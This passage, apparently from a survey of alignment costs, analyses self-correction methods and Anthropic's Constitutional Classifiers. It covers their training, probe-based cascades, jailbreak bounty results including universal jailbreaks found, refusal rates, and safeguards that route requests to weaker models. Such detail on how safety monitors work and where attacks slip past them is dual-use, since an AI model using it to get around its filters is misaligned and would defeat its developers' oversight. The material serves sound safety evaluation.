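| GPT-4 | +20.0 / +9.7 | +26.6 / +15.3 | +17.5 / +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0 / +24.1 | +30.1 / +14.4 | +36.6 / +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0 / +7.7 | +12.8 / −11.6 | +15.4 / +9.0 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | −0.5 / +27.4 | +15.0 / +11.1 | +17.8 / +19.5 |

The paper concludes that Aligner outperforms both alternatives, but self-critique improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did. Self-critique was less reliable for safety and made Beaver-7B, which already had safety training, more harmful. It also takes more computation when the model is large. Having a 70B model write its answer twice about doubles the computation, plus more for any critique, whereas a 7B corrector adds about a fifth.

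A model that can write a better answer may still not notice that its first one was wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats finding an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, possibly because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to recognise. If so, self-correction would help less as models improve, but would require the same amount of computation.

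### Training on the corrected answers

A developer can remove the delay by training the original model on the corrector's output. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on answers that the 7B corrector had improved. Supervised fine-tuning raised harmlessness by 63.7 and helpfulness by 14.0. DPO, which taught the model to prefer the corrected answers to the originals, raised harmlessness by 57.1 but lowered helpfulness by 51.3, because the model became cautious and gave less information. The effect on helpfulness of moving alignment back into the weights therefore depended heavily on the training method, even with the same corrections.

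## Safety classifiers around a deployed model

Unlike a corrector, a filter can't spoil a good answer by rewriting it. Anthropic puts filters called Constitutional Classifiers around its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first practical version, from 2025, added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Its 2026 successor adds about 1% on a large model and refused about one request in 2,000 when Anthropic tested it on real traffic. Researchers have tested most inference-time methods only on benchmarks.

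### From written rules to a filter

The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about which categories of content to block and which to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a helpful-only model to write requests and answers for each category. They translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

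The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as it appears, so the user can start reading at once. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the program stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

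The user may still see something dangerous before an output classifier stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts. In 117 of them (1.17%), a judge model classified the text visible before the stop as containing harmful information.

### The cost of the first version

Sharma and colleagues designed an early prototype to put security ahead of everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The researchers estimate that about 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the participants' reports answered all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service,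 which made it useless as a product.

The updated version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless subjects, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The researchers measured three things:

- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** Of 10,000 machine-generated attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers.
- **Refusals.** In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, adds that this increase was not statistically significant.
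- **Computing.** The 23.7% is an estimate from Anthropic's prices per token, not a measurement of waiting time. The exchanges used for the estimate averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so about 97% of the classifiers' cost came from reading the input.

Wider protection led to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

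In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a model whose classifiers guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough.

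Harmlessness training alone did little against determined attackers. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming (testing by people who try to break a system), attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without this training and 14% against one with it. Adding both classifiers cut the rate to 0.5%. The attackers had often reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, which partly explains why so few attacks succeeded even against the model without harmlessness training.

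### Reusing the model's own activations

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), judges each answer together with its request, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. A single classifier that did this for all traffic used 50% more compute than the original pair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces the compute by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more demanding one only on exchanges that the first check flags. The first check can raise many false alarms, since a flagged exchange only goes to the second check.

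In the final design, the low-compute check is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

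The probe is harder to train than to use because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may have a harmless opening. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight each position's error by the exponential of its averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last one gets 99.7% of the total weight. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

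If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose a student asks why swimming pools smell of chlorine, and the probe scores the question 1.5 while the classifier scores it −4. The final score is 0.825 − 1.8, or about −1, which is below a threshold of zero, so the student gets an answer. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

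The compute saving comes from how often each classifier runs. Suppose running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. In an earlier cascade, the first classifier screened all traffic using a third as much compute and sent about 10% to the second stage, for a total of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. If the first stage uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

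Anthropic estimates that the successor would add roughly 1% overhead to traffic for Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter, but its first stage screens for subjects such as biology instead of signs of a jailbreak.

### Red-team results for four designs

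Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing, relative to the original design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
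|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the designs. If it were as vulnerable as the original, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original's rate, which is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. This comparison is also rough, because the designs guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

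Participants in the paid bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the last design in about 1,700 hours. They found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could do.

The refusal rate for the last design comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The classifiers ran as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording their decisions without acting on them. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a rate of 0.036%, which matches the rate for the two-stage cascade.

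### A million harmless requests a day

Small percentages can still affect many people, so the next table applies each rate to a million harmless requests. It counts every refusal as a mistake, which slightly overstates the problem because some of the real traffic was presumably harmful.

| System | Rate | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 update, broad rules | 1.74% | 17,400 |
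| 2025 update, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Original design, later production measurement | 0.073% | 730 |
| Cascade with probe | 0.05% | 500 |

If each request comes from a different person, the newest system refuses 500 people a day. That compares well with training on beneficial-trait data in the OpenAI experiment, where refusals in everyday conversations rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 per million. However, that training aimed at a much wider range of behaviour.

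Anthropic describes the newest refusal rate, 0.05%, as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that earlier figure was based on 19 extra refusals and narrower rules. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the original design in production, and most of the engineering gain was in compute efficiency.

Most of the classifier's refusals can also be mistaken. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive with the million harmless ones, and the classifier catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it refuses 595 requests, about five in six of which are harmless. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01% for even half the refusals to be correct.

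False alarms also fall unevenly: a novelist might never see one while a chemist sees many. If they struck at random, someone who sent ten requests a day would have an 84% chance of at least one in a year. Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 update on 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations, and it blocked 3.4% of them on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. It also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so spending more on computing could recover some of the lost coverage. Llama Guard blocked about a third of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in the AlignBeam tests. Such questions are rare in everyday use, which helps explain why average false-alarm rates on real traffic are much lower.

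### One model under two levels of safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broader filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked requests went to a less capable model. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to that model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

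A direct measurement of capability loss followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap comes from tasks where earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. paddo also points out that none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity. They involved subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs.

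The 5.1-point gap amounts to only three or four tasks, and its exact size is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. Mythos also keeps some safeguards, so the gap doesn't measure the full effect of safeguards on the score. Still, the gap can't come from a change to the weights. A filter doesn't change the answers it permits, but a developer who counts only those answers will miss the tasks it wrongly routes to a weaker model.

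Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos as a remedy for specialists. This restores some of the lost coverage but turns part of the alignment tax into applications and background checks. In September the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

### What the filter leaves to the model

A separate classifier is easier to update than a model's weights. In July 2026, Fable 5 returned after US export controls with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases this classifier blocks the jailbreak that led to the controls. The weights had not changed, but paddo recalls that the classifier was passing hard tasks to an older model, which made users think Fable 5 had become less intelligent.

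The 2026 system is good evidence of a reduced alignment tax for the harms it covers. It uses a few percent of the computing the original design needed, with no measurable loss of security, and it rarely affects ordinary users. But preventing those harms is only a small part of alignment. When Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical-weapons classifiers, their examples of requests to allow included ones about phishing scams and counterfeit money, because these were unrelated to chemical weapons. The model's training still has to address such requests, along with flattery, dishonesty and bad advice, so adding a classifier does little to reduce the rest of alignment training.

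A deployed system can behave slightly worse than the model inside it. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by paddo, reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

A classifier also doesn't change the model itself, so the protection disappears wherever the classifier isn't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months.
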